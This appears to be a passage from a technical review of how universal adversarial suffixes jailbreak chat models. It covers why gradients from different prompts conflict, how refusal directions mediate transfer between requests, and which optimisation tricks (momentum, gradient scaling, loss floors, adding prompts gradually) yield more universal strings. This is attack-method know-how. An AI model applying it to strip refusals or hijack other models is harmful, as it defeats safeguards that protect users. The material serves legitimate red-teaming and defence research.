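The closest measurement comes from Sadrieh's thesis, which compares the gradients of different templates applied to the same examples during training of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each dataset had about five templates on average, and an example's expected answer was the same in all of them. These gradients are with respect to the model's weights, so they describe how training would change the model to suit each wording, not how swapping a token in the input would change the loss.

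Gradients from different templates had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger. Even the least similar pair averaged 0.29, so the templates did not conflict by the usual test, which is a negative cosine. But the gradient's sign differed between at least two templates on 57% of the smaller model's weights and 64% of the larger model's trained weights. Averaging the gradients reduced their length by 20% in the smaller model and 18% in the larger.

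Moderate agreement between the gradients is enough to explain the sign disagreements, without supposing a further, hidden conflict. If five gradients have normally distributed entries and a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, we should expect at least two of them to disagree in sign on two-thirds of the entries. For five unrelated gradients, the figure would be 94%. The loss of length is also about what the cosines imply, since five gradients of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.54 have a surviving fraction of 0.79.

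The disagreement was greatest in the early layers. In the larger model, the average cosine for the attention weights rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.60 in the last. Sadrieh suggests this is because the early layers deal with surface wording and the later ones with something more abstract, but the thesis does not test this. If so, differences in wording might strongly affect a string search, because the gradient for an input token also has to pass back through the early layers.

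It is less clear that the disagreement hurt the results much. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) report similar measurements and blame this disagreement for the weaker results they got when a training batch contained every template for each example. But the differences were small. On the smaller Llama model, the average score with these batches was 0.524, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.531 when the templates were shuffled at random. On a Qwen model of similar size, the average was slightly higher with these batches, at 0.556 against 0.554.

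Sadrieh notes that a cosine of 0.54 is high compared with the values Yu and colleagues reported for different tasks. This only loosely supports the expectation about paraphrases, because the two sets of measurements come from different models and kinds of data.

Different requests can also have well-aligned weight gradients if they share certain properties, such as harmfulness. *GradSafe* (2024) uses this to detect harmful requests by pairing each request with the reply "Sure" and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the finding that harmful requests produce gradients with high cosine similarity to one another, while harmless requests produce gradients less similar to those.

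The choice of reply makes a large difference to detection. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, *GradSafe* scored 0.936 with "Sure", 0.914 with "I'm sorry" and 0.687 with the neutral "I". The high scores came from replies that clearly accept or reject the request. In each case, *GradSafe* used the same short reply for every request, whereas targets that restate their own requests differ across a batch.

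These methods compare only selected groups of weights, so they do not show that different requests agree as well as paraphrases do. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026), a later defence on the same principle, picks its groups by comparing the gradients of known harmful requests with each other and with those of harmless requests. Agreement in those groups partly results from the selection, whereas Sadrieh's cosines cover all the weights in training. The 2025 paper on co-occurrence adds that cosine similarity can understate what two gradients have in common, because gradients that are large on the same weights but opposite in sign get a low score.

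Ball and colleagues found that a string optimised on one request is only slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning. Similarity of meaning accounted for between 0% and 4.8% of the variation in success, depending on the model and on how they measured similarity. When the analysis also included differences between individual requests and between individual strings, it explained 61% to 79% of the variation, so the difficulty of the request and the strength of the string mattered far more than how alike two requests were.

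However, the 100 requests in that experiment were all different, so it provides little evidence about close paraphrases. In a separate test, Ball and colleagues reworded each request in ten ways. Strings worked slightly less often on rewordings that raised the model's activation along its refusal direction, an internal signal that is strong when the model is about to refuse. The correlations were −0.08 for a Qwen model and −0.18 for a Llama model. Rewording a request can therefore change how strongly the model resists it, though this link is weak.

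Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the gradients of several prompts on the tokens of one shared string. Such a test would need one batch of paraphrases and one of different requests, with the same model, string and kind of target text for both. Researchers could then compute the predicted effect of every token swap on every prompt, subtract the current token's slope as described earlier, and compare the surviving fraction between the two batches.

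The closest measurement on the input side comes from images. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a search for one image patch that disrupts a robot-control model at several steps of its computation. It reports a survival ratio for the gradients on the patch, which falls as more of the gradient cancels. The ratio was 0.94 when the search targeted three steps, 0.88 for five and 0.45 for ten, and the patch's success rate fell from 92% to 77% and then to 14.9%. Gradients on a shared input can therefore cancel substantially when one perturbation has to serve many objectives. But these objectives were steps in one model's computation and the input was a patch of pixels, so the figures don't show how much paraphrases conflict over a string of tokens.

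## If the gradients conflict, why do strings that work on many prompts exist?

Conflicting gradients make a shared string harder to find and limit how well it can work on each prompt. A shared string can still exist if the gradients also have something in common. They seem to have something in common when the goal is to stop a chat model refusing, because refusal depends on much the same internal mechanism for every request. A string that disrupts this mechanism on one request will often disrupt it on others.

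### How averaging uncovers a small shared part

The previous section defined the shared part of the gradients as their average over the batch. A universal string also has to work on held-out prompts, so from here on the shared part means whatever is common to the gradients of all prompts of the relevant kind, including those outside the batch. The private part is whatever is specific to one prompt. The batch average is then an estimate of the shared part that still contains some of the private parts.

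An invented example shows how good this estimate can be. Suppose every gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 5, and the private parts point in independent random directions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and the lengths and cosines below treat them as exactly so. By Pythagoras, each gradient has length √(1² + 5²) = 5.10, and its cosine with the shared part is 1/5.10, or 0.20. Two prompts' gradients have a cosine of about 1/26, or 0.04, so small that chance makes it negative for many pairs. With 100 entries in each gradient, about 35% of pairs would conflict.

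Averaging n gradients leaves the shared part unchanged, because it is the same in all of them, but the private parts partly cancel. The sum of n vectors of length 5 at right angles to each other has length 5√n, so their average has length 5/√n. The cosine between the batch average and the shared part is therefore

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 25/n}}$$

The last two columns of this table give the fall in loss that the slopes predict for a step of length 1 against the batch average:

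| Prompts in the batch | Private part left in the average | Cosine with the shared part | Gain on a prompt in the batch | Gain on a held-out prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

A step chosen for one prompt helps that prompt a lot and others very little. A step chosen for 100 prompts helps held-out prompts almost as much as those in the batch. Although the private part of every gradient is five times as long as the shared part, the average of 100 gradients points mostly along the shared part.

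A prompt could gain 5.10 from the step if it had its own string, but a shared step can gain at most 1 on held-out prompts, however large the batch.

The surviving fraction is a poor guide to whether the gradients have a shared part. In this example it falls from 0.28 for 25 prompts to 0.22 for 100, even though the average becomes more useful. For 25 prompts with no shared part, it would still be 0.20. The gain on held-out prompts is a much better guide, since it would be zero without a shared part.

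### When the private parts cluster

The private parts cancel in this example only because they are unrelated. If every prompt in the batch were a geography question, each private part of length 5 would consist of a topic part of length 3, shared by all geography questions, and an individual part of length 4 at right angles to it. Averaging would shrink the individual parts but not the topic part.

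The cosine between the average and the shared part is now 0.31 for both 25 and 100 prompts, and it can never exceed 1/√10, or about 0.32. Adding more geography questions barely helps, while 25 prompts on 25 unrelated topics would give 0.71, as before.

A held-out set made up of geography questions would also make the string look far more universal than it is. A step based on the 25 geography questions would lower the loss by 3.07 on a new geography question but by only 0.31 on a prompt about something else.

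### The refusal direction

The example assumes a shared part. The best evidence that one exists for refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and each position after the instruction, they subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then used a separate set of instructions to choose the most effective candidate, which is the refusal direction.

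When they removed the component along this direction from the activations at every layer and position, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, the models began refusing those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and called it potentially harmful. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which suggests that the direction is fairly specific to refusal.

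The chain rule connects this finding to gradients. Let rᵢ be how strongly prompt i activates the refusal direction. The gradient of that prompt's loss with respect to the string can then be written as

$$\nabla \ell_i = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial r_i}\,\nabla r_i + \text{effects by other routes}$$

For a request that the model tends to refuse, lowering rᵢ makes a compliant opening more likely, so the first factor is positive. The gradients therefore share a component to the extent that the same token swaps lower rᵢ for different prompts. A common refusal direction does not guarantee this, because a swap affects rᵢ through attention, which mixes the string with the request.

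Arditi and colleagues took an adversarial string that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and tested it on 128 harmful requests that the model refused. They ran each request alone, with the string, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active for the requests alone and with random strings. With the adversarial string, its activation fell to about the level seen for harmless instructions. The same string therefore moved the model's activations in the same direction on many requests.

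This experiment used one string on one small model and measured activations instead of gradients. Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the direction represents. It could represent something like harm or danger, with refusal as a consequence.

Some evidence suggests that separate searches arrive at similar solutions. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares strings from different source models by the internal features they activate. It identifies these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The overlap between two strings is the number of features both activate, divided by the number at least one activates. It averaged 0.36 between adversarial strings and 0.09 between adversarial strings and random ones. We would expect less overlap if the searches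 had mainly exploited quirks of their own prompts.

### One direction or several?

Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones in which every direction controlled refusal. A cone is the set of all positive combinations of several basic directions. They also found separate directions where intervening on one did not affect the others.

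There could still be a shared part, but it may span several directions. If two requests trigger refusal through different mixtures of these directions, a token swap that reduces one direction will help them by different amounts, so part of what looks like a shared mechanism is specific to each request.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories of request, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

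The categories also formed two clusters, one of refusals on grounds of safety or content policy and one of refusals due to missing information or ability. So the parts that prompts don't all share may cluster by the reason for refusing. Optimising on a batch of only harmful requests could find what those requests share but miss what a broader set of refusals has in common.

A cosine of 0.5 between two categories would imply shared and private parts of equal length, which is much more favourable than the one-to-five ratio in the example above. The comparison is rough because these are directions in the activations, and the string's gradient also depends on how the tokens affect those activations. The cosines may also be somewhat inflated, because for most categories Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the same pool of harmless prompts, which by itself makes the directions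 more alike.

Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, with about the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusal in all of them.

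Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features specific to particular topics and styles, which matches the division into shared and private parts.

### What predicts whether a string works on a new request

If strings work by suppressing refusal, strings that push the model further from the refusal direction should succeed more often. Ball and colleagues tested this with the 10,000 strings per model described earlier. For each combination of request and string, they measured how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction, how much the string reduced this activation (the "suffix push"), and how far the string moved the activations in other directions.

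They entered all three measures into one statistical model that allowed for some requests and strings being generally more successful than others. The next table gives the results as multipliers on the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). Each multiplier is for an increase of one standard deviation in one measure, with the others at their averages.

| Model | Larger push | Stronger initial refusal activation | Variation explained by the three measures | Variation explained by similarity of meaning |
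|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | ×21 | ×0.28 | 69% | 0.6–4.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | ×32 | ×0.008 | 50% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ×37 | ×0.25 | 59% | 0.4–3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ×2.9 | ×0.84 (not significant) | 19% | 0.3–0.8% |

The push was the strongest of the three predictors for every model except Vicuna, where the request's initial activation mattered more. Movement in other directions had smaller effects, positive for two models and negative for the other two. The percentages in the last column come from a separate analysis and are given as ranges because the researchers measured similarity in two ways.

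A simple threshold would produce much of this pattern. Suppose that each request has a level of resistance, and that a string works on any request whose resistance is lower than the string's push. If three requests have resistances of 2, 4 and 6, a string with a push of 3 works on the first, and a string with a push of 5 works on the first two, whichever request each string was optimised on. Some requests would then be vulnerable to many strings, and some strings would work on many requests, as Ball and colleagues found. A threshold would also explain why the similarity between the original request and the new one matters so little.

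The threshold fits Llama 3.2 less well, where the three measures explain only 19% of the variation. The push may also be a weaker predictor than it appears, because the researchers measured it on the same request whose outcome they wanted to predict, with the string already attached and the model about to reply. By then, a weak refusal signal may be almost the same thing as the outcome.

Ball and colleagues got better evidence of cause by changing the search on Llama 3.2 so that it also rewarded a larger push. At best, this raised the success rate over 40,000 combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%, but rewarding the push too strongly lowered it below 1.4%. The push therefore seems to have some causal role, though the gain in this test was small.

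### Why the effect carries over between requests

Attention probably explains how one string can lower the refusal signal for requests with different content. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. These heads normally drew most of their information from the harmful request. When the adversarial string was attached, their attention shifted towards the string, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Random strings didn't have this effect.

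As the previous section described, Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same competition between string and request in Gemma 2 2B, at the marker tokens just before the reply. The string and those markers are the same in every prompt, which could be why token swaps that strengthen the path between them for one prompt tend to strengthen it for others. This is an inference, because nobody has measured how much of the string's gradient passes along this path.

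Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the attention effect is a property of the string or only reflects which attempts succeeded. They scored 350 strings by their contribution to the attention output at the last marker. When they used only attempts that the model had refused, strings that worked on more requests overall still scored higher. The pattern also held when they scored every string on one randomly chosen request. A string's effect on attention is therefore visible even when the string fails, as we would expect if it has a general strength that is enough for some requests but not others. They also found that damping this attention weakens the strings (see the section on defence).

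In another test, the researchers wrote the first words of a compliant reply for the model and let it continue. The success rate was still higher with an adversarial string than with a meaningless one, so the adversarial strings do more than make the target text likely. This helps explain how one string can work on many requests even though much of each target text is specific to its request.

### Are strings optimised on one prompt inherently universal?

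In the example with shared and private parts, a step based on one prompt gives other prompts a gain of only 0.20. Yet *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the strings these searches find as "inherently prompt-universal", even when they are optimised on a single request. Its introduction makes the more cautious claim that under 10% of the strings are universal.

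In one experiment, researchers optimised a separate string for each of 50 harmful requests and then tested every string on all 50. On Llama 2, the strings worked on the requests they were optimised for 34% of the time, while the best single string worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

The researchers used the same 50 requests to choose the best string and to score it, which favours lucky strings. If all 50 strings had a true success rate of 5% and each success were independent, the best of them would score at least 12% about 85% of the time. Luck could account for much of the 18% on Llama 3, but not for the rise from 34% to 88% on Llama 2.

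Even the average string did better across all 50 requests than the strings did on the requests they were optimised for. This couldn't happen if each search had found the best string for its request, since every search could have found the universal string. The researchers conclude that the searches fall well short of the optimum. They also found that a string's universality varied considerably between searches that differed only in random seed, and that some source requests produced better strings than others. The invented example describes a single ideal step, so it doesn't predict what an imperfect search will find after many token swaps.

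Other studies avoid the problem of picking the best string by reporting the average success rate of single-prompt strings. Ben-Tov and colleagues give averages over 30 strings for each of three models. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports a test of 15 strings, found by searches on five models, on Mistral 7B. The researchers applied each string to 29 requests it was not optimised for, and also report rates for three other models.

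| Study | Model tested | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% |
| *AnchorRep* | Mistral 7B | 51.3% |
| *AnchorRep* | Qwen 1.5 14B | 5.3% |
| *AnchorRep* | Llama 3 8B | under 1% |
| *AnchorRep* | Vicuna 7B | under 1% |

The rates range from under 1% to over 50%, so universality depends heavily on the model. *AnchorRep* attributes the high rate on Mistral to weak safety training, and its data support this. Strings from only ten rounds of search worked on 30% of new requests, compared with 36% after 500 rounds, so a string doesn't need to be very general to work on this model.

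The low average for Vicuna in *AnchorRep* doesn't show that Vicuna has no universal strings. Huang, Shah and colleagues reported that their best string from another model worked on 94% of requests to a version of Vicuna. That figure is for a single string rather than an average, and the two studies also used different strings and different methods of judging success.

In the *AnchorRep* test on Mistral, strings also did no better on new requests from the same category as the original. Strings optimised on cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests, but on 79% of requests in a general illegal activity category and 100% of those about misinformation. Strings from most categories worked well on the misinformation requests, which again suggests that resistance varies by request. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) likewise reports that a string optimised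 on a batch of prompts from different categories worked on unseen categories (see the section on choosing the batch).

If averaging reveals the shared part, optimising on several requests should produce more general strings than optimising on one. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared strings optimised jointly on ten requests with strings optimised on each of the ten separately. On Gemma 2, the joint string beat all the single-prompt ones in each of three repeats. On Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, however, about a third of the single-prompt strings beat the joint one. A better average gradient therefore does not reliably lead to a better string. The gradients may still have a shared part, because runs vary so much that ten separate searches have a good chance of producing a strong string.

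The clearest counterexample comes from an attack with a goal other than overcoming refusal. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs*, searched for strings that make a model give one exact reply to ordinary questions. They optimised a string on one prompt, tested it on 1,000 others and repeated this 50 times. The average success rate was 0.6%.

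The scoring was stricter, since many different answers count as complying with a harmful request but only one matches the exact sentence. A fixed reply is also harder to produce through a shared mechanism. To overcome refusal, a string can weaken a signal that the model already uses for many requests, and the request then determines the content of the answer. To produce a fixed reply, the string has to override the question and also supply the content. A string found on one prompt may do this in a way that relies on that prompt's wording. Strings optimised on a batch of varied prompts did far better, so strings that work on many prompts exist for this goal too, even though single-prompt searches rarely found them.

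## How far does averaging over the prompts go?

The plain average gives every prompt in the batch equal weight, both in the summed gradient used to shortlist token swaps and in the summed loss used to choose between them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, from November 2026, still uses this method, and every swap in its search for a shared string depends on the summed gradients of the training prompts.

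Averaging works best when the prompts' gradients are about equally long and the parts specific to each prompt are unrelated. Researchers have developed several fixes for cases where these conditions don't hold, mostly in work on images.

### Scaling each gradient to unit length

Dividing each gradient by its length before adding stops a prompt with a long gradient from outweighing the others. For the example pair (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the scaled gradients are (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.89, 0.45), and their sum points almost entirely along the second coordinate. The table gives the predicted changes for a step of length 1, first for this pair and then for the same pair with the first gradient three times as long.

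| Gradients added | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, unscaled | −2.24 | 0 | −2.24 |
| Original pair, scaled | −1.21 | −0.86 | −2.07 |
| First gradient tripled, unscaled | −9.30 | +1.24 | −8.06 |
| First gradient tripled, scaled | −3.63 | −0.86 | −4.49 |

With two prompts, scaling the gradients to equal length gives up some of the total improvement so that the step lowers both losses, unless the gradients are exactly opposite. Both losses fall because the sum of two vectors of equal length points in the direction halfway between them.

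Zou and colleagues clipped each prompt's gradient to unit length before adding it to the others. Strictly, clipping shortens long gradients and leaves short ones alone, whereas scaling also lengthens the short ones. The difference matters for a prompt that already produces its target text, because its gradient is very short. Scaling gives that gradient the same weight as the others, which protects the prompt from swaps that would undo its success but leaves less weight for failing prompts, which need it more.

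Scaling each prompt's predictions to unit length before adding them affects only the shortlist. In the four-swap example from the section on gradient conflict, tripling prompt 1's predictions moved swap b from first place to third. With scaling, the totals are −0.13 for a, −0.42 for b, −0.27 for c and −0.18 for d, so b, the only swap that helps both prompts, is first again. If the shortlist has room for two swaps, it holds b and c, and b wins when the search measures the true losses, assuming the predictions are accurate. If it has room for all four, a wins because it lowers the total loss by 9, even though it raises prompt 2's loss by 3. The second stage still adds unscaled losses, so one prompt can dominate there.

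### Clipping the loss on prompts already won

Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss so that no single image dominates the average. Once an image's loss reaches the cap, its gradient is zero, so later steps depend only on the images that the pattern has not yet fooled. On the Inception-V3 classifier, the capped loss produced a stronger pattern than the uncapped loss.

A search towards a target text lowers the loss, so the equivalent is a floor, and any loss below the floor counts as equal to it. Suppose prompt A has a loss of 0.30, so the target already has a probability of 0.74, and prompt B has a loss of 2.30, so the target has a probability of 0.10. The search is choosing between two swaps.

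| Swap | New loss on A | New loss on B | Fall in the total | Fall with a floor of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| y | 0.30 | 1.96 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The plain total ranks x higher, though x mostly makes an existing success more certain. With the floor, y ranks higher, which helps the prompt that is still failing. But a prompt below the floor has no gradient, so it doesn't influence the shortlist, and the search detects a swap that ruins such a prompt only when it measures the true losses. Unit scaling gives full weight to prompts that have already succeeded, while a loss floor gives them none.

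### Momentum

Many searches use only one or a few prompts from the batch at each step, because each prompt adds computation. The gradient therefore changes from step to step with the choice of prompts. Momentum smooths out these changes by stepping along a running average of recent gradients.

Momentum averages over prompts that the search sees at different times. Suppose a search alternates between the two prompts of the worked example. Without momentum, it follows (3, 1) and (−2, 1) in turn. If it instead follows the average of the new gradient and the previous running average, it soon settles into alternating between (1.33, 1) and (−0.33, 1). The swings in the first number shrink from 5 to 1.67, while the second number, which the prompts share, stays at 1.

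Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, tested momentum with batches of 20 harmful requests, scoring each string on 100 requests that included those 20. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, momentum raised the average success rate from 38.1% to 48.6%, and the average of each run's best result from 72.7% to 86.1%. The gains on Mistral-7B were smaller, from 58.7% to 61.9% for the average and from 80.3% to 82.5% for the best results. On Vicuna, the strongest momentum setting did worse than the moderate one, and the weakest gave a lower average than no momentum. Zhang and Wei attribute the decline at the strongest setting to too much emphasis on stability. Old gradients also become less accurate with every swap, because they were calculated for strings that the search has since changed.

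The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of momentum. In Zhang and Wei's procedure, each step takes the gradient of one prompt and chooses the swap by that prompt's loss alone. Their version without momentum therefore does no averaging across prompts, whereas the method of Zou and colleagues sums both gradients and losses. Zhang and Wei also picked each run's best result using the same requests they used for scoring.

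When each string is optimised for a single prompt, averaging is possible only over steps, and the benefit nearly disappears. Zhang and Wei's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 75.0% to 76.0% at the setting that worked best for batches. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) also found in *PAL* that momentum did not improve their single-prompt search.

### Adding gradients before taking signs

Image attacks often discard the gradient's size and keep only its signs, moving every pixel a fixed amount up or down. This is quick, but it can destroy information when successive gradients disagree. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrate the problem with four pixels and two successive gradients:

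| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Signs taken first, then added | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradients added first | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Pixels 1 and 4 have by far the largest slopes, but they don't move, because when we take signs before adding, a slope of −0.01 in one gradient cancels a slope of 1.00 or 0.70 in the other. If we add the gradients before taking signs, all four pixels move in the right direction.

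Large batches reduce this problem because their gradients are steadier and the attack takes fewer signed steps. But Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that very large batches produced patterns that worked on fewer images. They explain this by analogy with network training, where training with large batches tends to settle in narrow minima that don't hold up on new data. Their method tries to combine the benefits of small and large batches by moving a trial copy of the pattern through several small batches, adding up the gradients, and taking one signed step with the real pattern.

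They compared it with Shafahi and colleagues' average-loss method on five image classifiers, measuring the share of images whose label the pattern changed. With 10,000 training images, their method raised the average across the classifiers from 92.8% to 95.3%, with no gain on GoogleNet. With only 500 images, it raised the average from 63.0% to 78.6%. To check whether the extra gradient calculations explained the gain, they ran the same inner steps but kept the trial copy's own movements instead of the summed gradient, and that did much worse.

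Gradient aggregation's advantage over other methods is less certain. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the 10,000-image test in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. Gradient aggregation averaged 94.98%, while an older method that alters the training images averaged 94.88% and was ahead on three of the five classifiers. Their own method averaged 95.92%. It takes steps with the Adam optimiser instead of gradient signs and varies the network and the images during the search, but its objective is still an average loss.

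Choosing a token in a string search loses information much as taking signs does, because the search keeps one swap and discards the sizes of the gradient entries. If the search makes a swap after each prompt, a swap for the second prompt can undo a more valuable one made for the first. Adding the prompts' gradients before choosing a swap avoids this. That is an inference from the image results, as Liu, Zhong and colleagues did not test text.

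### How much of the image gain carries over

Shafahi and colleagues also compared update rules that use the same average gradient. Their classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right on 95.2% of unaltered test images. A pattern found with plain gradient steps cut its accuracy to 42.56%. Patterns found with other rules cut it further, to 13.08% with momentum, 13.30% with Adam and 13.79% with signed steps.

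All four methods maximised the same loss with the same nominal step size. Shafahi and colleagues note that signed steps and Adam are less sensitive to step size and converge faster, so plain steps may have been too small. Momentum can lengthen steps as well as steady them. These methods rescale the combined gradient, not each image's gradient, so the result isn't evidence for scaling each prompt's gradient separately.

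Much of this gain does not carry over to a string search, because multiplying the combined gradient by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of the token swaps, and the size of a swap doesn't depend on the gradient's length. Only fixes that change the direction of the combined gradient can help, such as averaging over more prompts or scaling each prompt's gradient before adding them.

### The 2023 experiment on language models

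Zou and colleagues optimised one string on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. They also optimised a separate string for each of 100 requests. The table shows the success rates for their method and for AutoPrompt, the earlier method it extends.

| Model and search | Separate string for each request | Shared string, 25 in the batch | Shared string, 100 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, greedy coordinate gradient | 99% | 100% | 98% |
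| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, greedy coordinate gradient | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

The shared string for Llama 2 succeeded far more often on held-out requests than strings optimised for single requests did on their own requests. Its success rate was 88% on the batch used to optimise it and 84% on held-out requests, and this small gap also suggests that it was not closely fitted to the batch.

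Later attempts with the same method were less successful. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) gives an average of 26.68% for shared strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using requests from the same collection. Individual strings ranged from 0.40% to 55.80%. The 84% therefore seems unusually good, and the result from a single shared string is weak evidence of what the method usually achieves.

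### How a shared string could do better

As with the single-prompt strings in the previous section, a shared string can beat separate ones only if the separate searches failed to find the best strings. Sitawarin and colleagues called the gap between 88% for the shared string and 56% for separate ones counter-intuitive and set out to improve the separate search. On 50 requests, their version succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 2 with the original number of steps and 94% with twice as many, while the original search levelled off at 56%. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the target text to match how the model normally begins a reply. Much of the 2023 gap therefore reflects a weak search with an awkward target, which optimising over a batch of prompts happened to overcome.

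Averaging could help a weak search in several ways. It reduces the influence of features specific to one request, some of which may lead only to poor solutions. Each request also has its own target wording, so a string that has to work for 25 requests can't rely on forcing any one wording and may be more likely to weaken refusal itself. The shared search also puts 25 requests' worth of computation into one string, and progress on one request may help with the rest. No experiment has separated these explanations.

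Averaging over requests didn't help every search. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt's shared string did worse than its separate strings. Its search may not be good enough to use the better signal from averaging, but with only one shared string per method, the result could also be luck.

The effect can occur without gradients, so cleaner gradients can't be the whole explanation. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The search made random edits to a short text and kept those that most increased the probability of a wrong answer. A separate search for each document changed the answer in 58 of 180 cases (32%). Strings scored by their average effect on ten documents changed 43% of answers on unseen documents. The shared strings did better on six of the twelve datasets and worse on the other six.

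When separate searches nearly always succeed, the shared string has no such advantage. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) looked for strings that make a chat model answer from a supplied document even when the document contradicts what the model knows, for example by stating that the BBC develops macOS. Separate strings worked on 98% to 100% of the documents, and shared strings worked on 80% to 98% of unseen ones. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which has a similar title to the 2023 paper, describes shared and separate strings as doing about equally well. However, each shared string was scored on the same 50 requests used to find it, so the comparison doesn't show how well shared strings work on new requests.

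### Adding prompts one at a time

Zou and colleagues began with one request and added another whenever the current string worked on all those already included. They found that this gave better results than optimising on every request from the start.

The earlier example with two words to change shows how this can help. A search on both prompts got stuck because each change alone helped one prompt as much as it hurt the other. A search on prompt 1 alone changes the first word, which lowers prompt 1's loss from 2.0 to 1.0, and then the second, which lowers it to 0.5. After both changes, prompt 2's loss is also 0.5. Leaving prompt 2 out lets the search pass through a string that is worse for prompt 2.

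Adding requests gradually may also help because, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found, a string optimised on one request often works on a few others, so it already works on some requests when the search adds them. However, the first requests can steer the string towards features specific to them, and the search then has to handle later requests from that starting point.

Ho and colleagues tested both schedules with 20 documents in the batch. The table shows how often the shared string made the model answer from an unseen document.

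| Schedule | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents added one at a time | 97.7% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| All documents from the start | 96.9% | 85.9% | 90.8% |

Using all the documents from the start worked better than adding them gradually on two models, most clearly on Gemma. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the rule for adding documents, which checked only whether the first token of the planted answer was the model's top choice. A document could fail this check even when the full answer was already right, which delayed adding the rest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference of less than one point on Llama means little, and even the larger gaps could be partly due to chance.

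Researchers still use the gradual approach. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes tests of defended models in which the search adds training prompts one at a time, starting each stage from the string found in the previous one. Which schedule is better seems to depend on the model and the rule for adding prompts, and no general result favours either. The order of the prompts also matters (see the section on choosing the batch).

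### Long runs and transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues also ran a search on 25 requests using four open models at once, and tested the strings on models outside the search. The loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and then levelled off. Success on the other models rose during the first half and fell during the second, which they took as a sign of overfitting to the four models used in the search.

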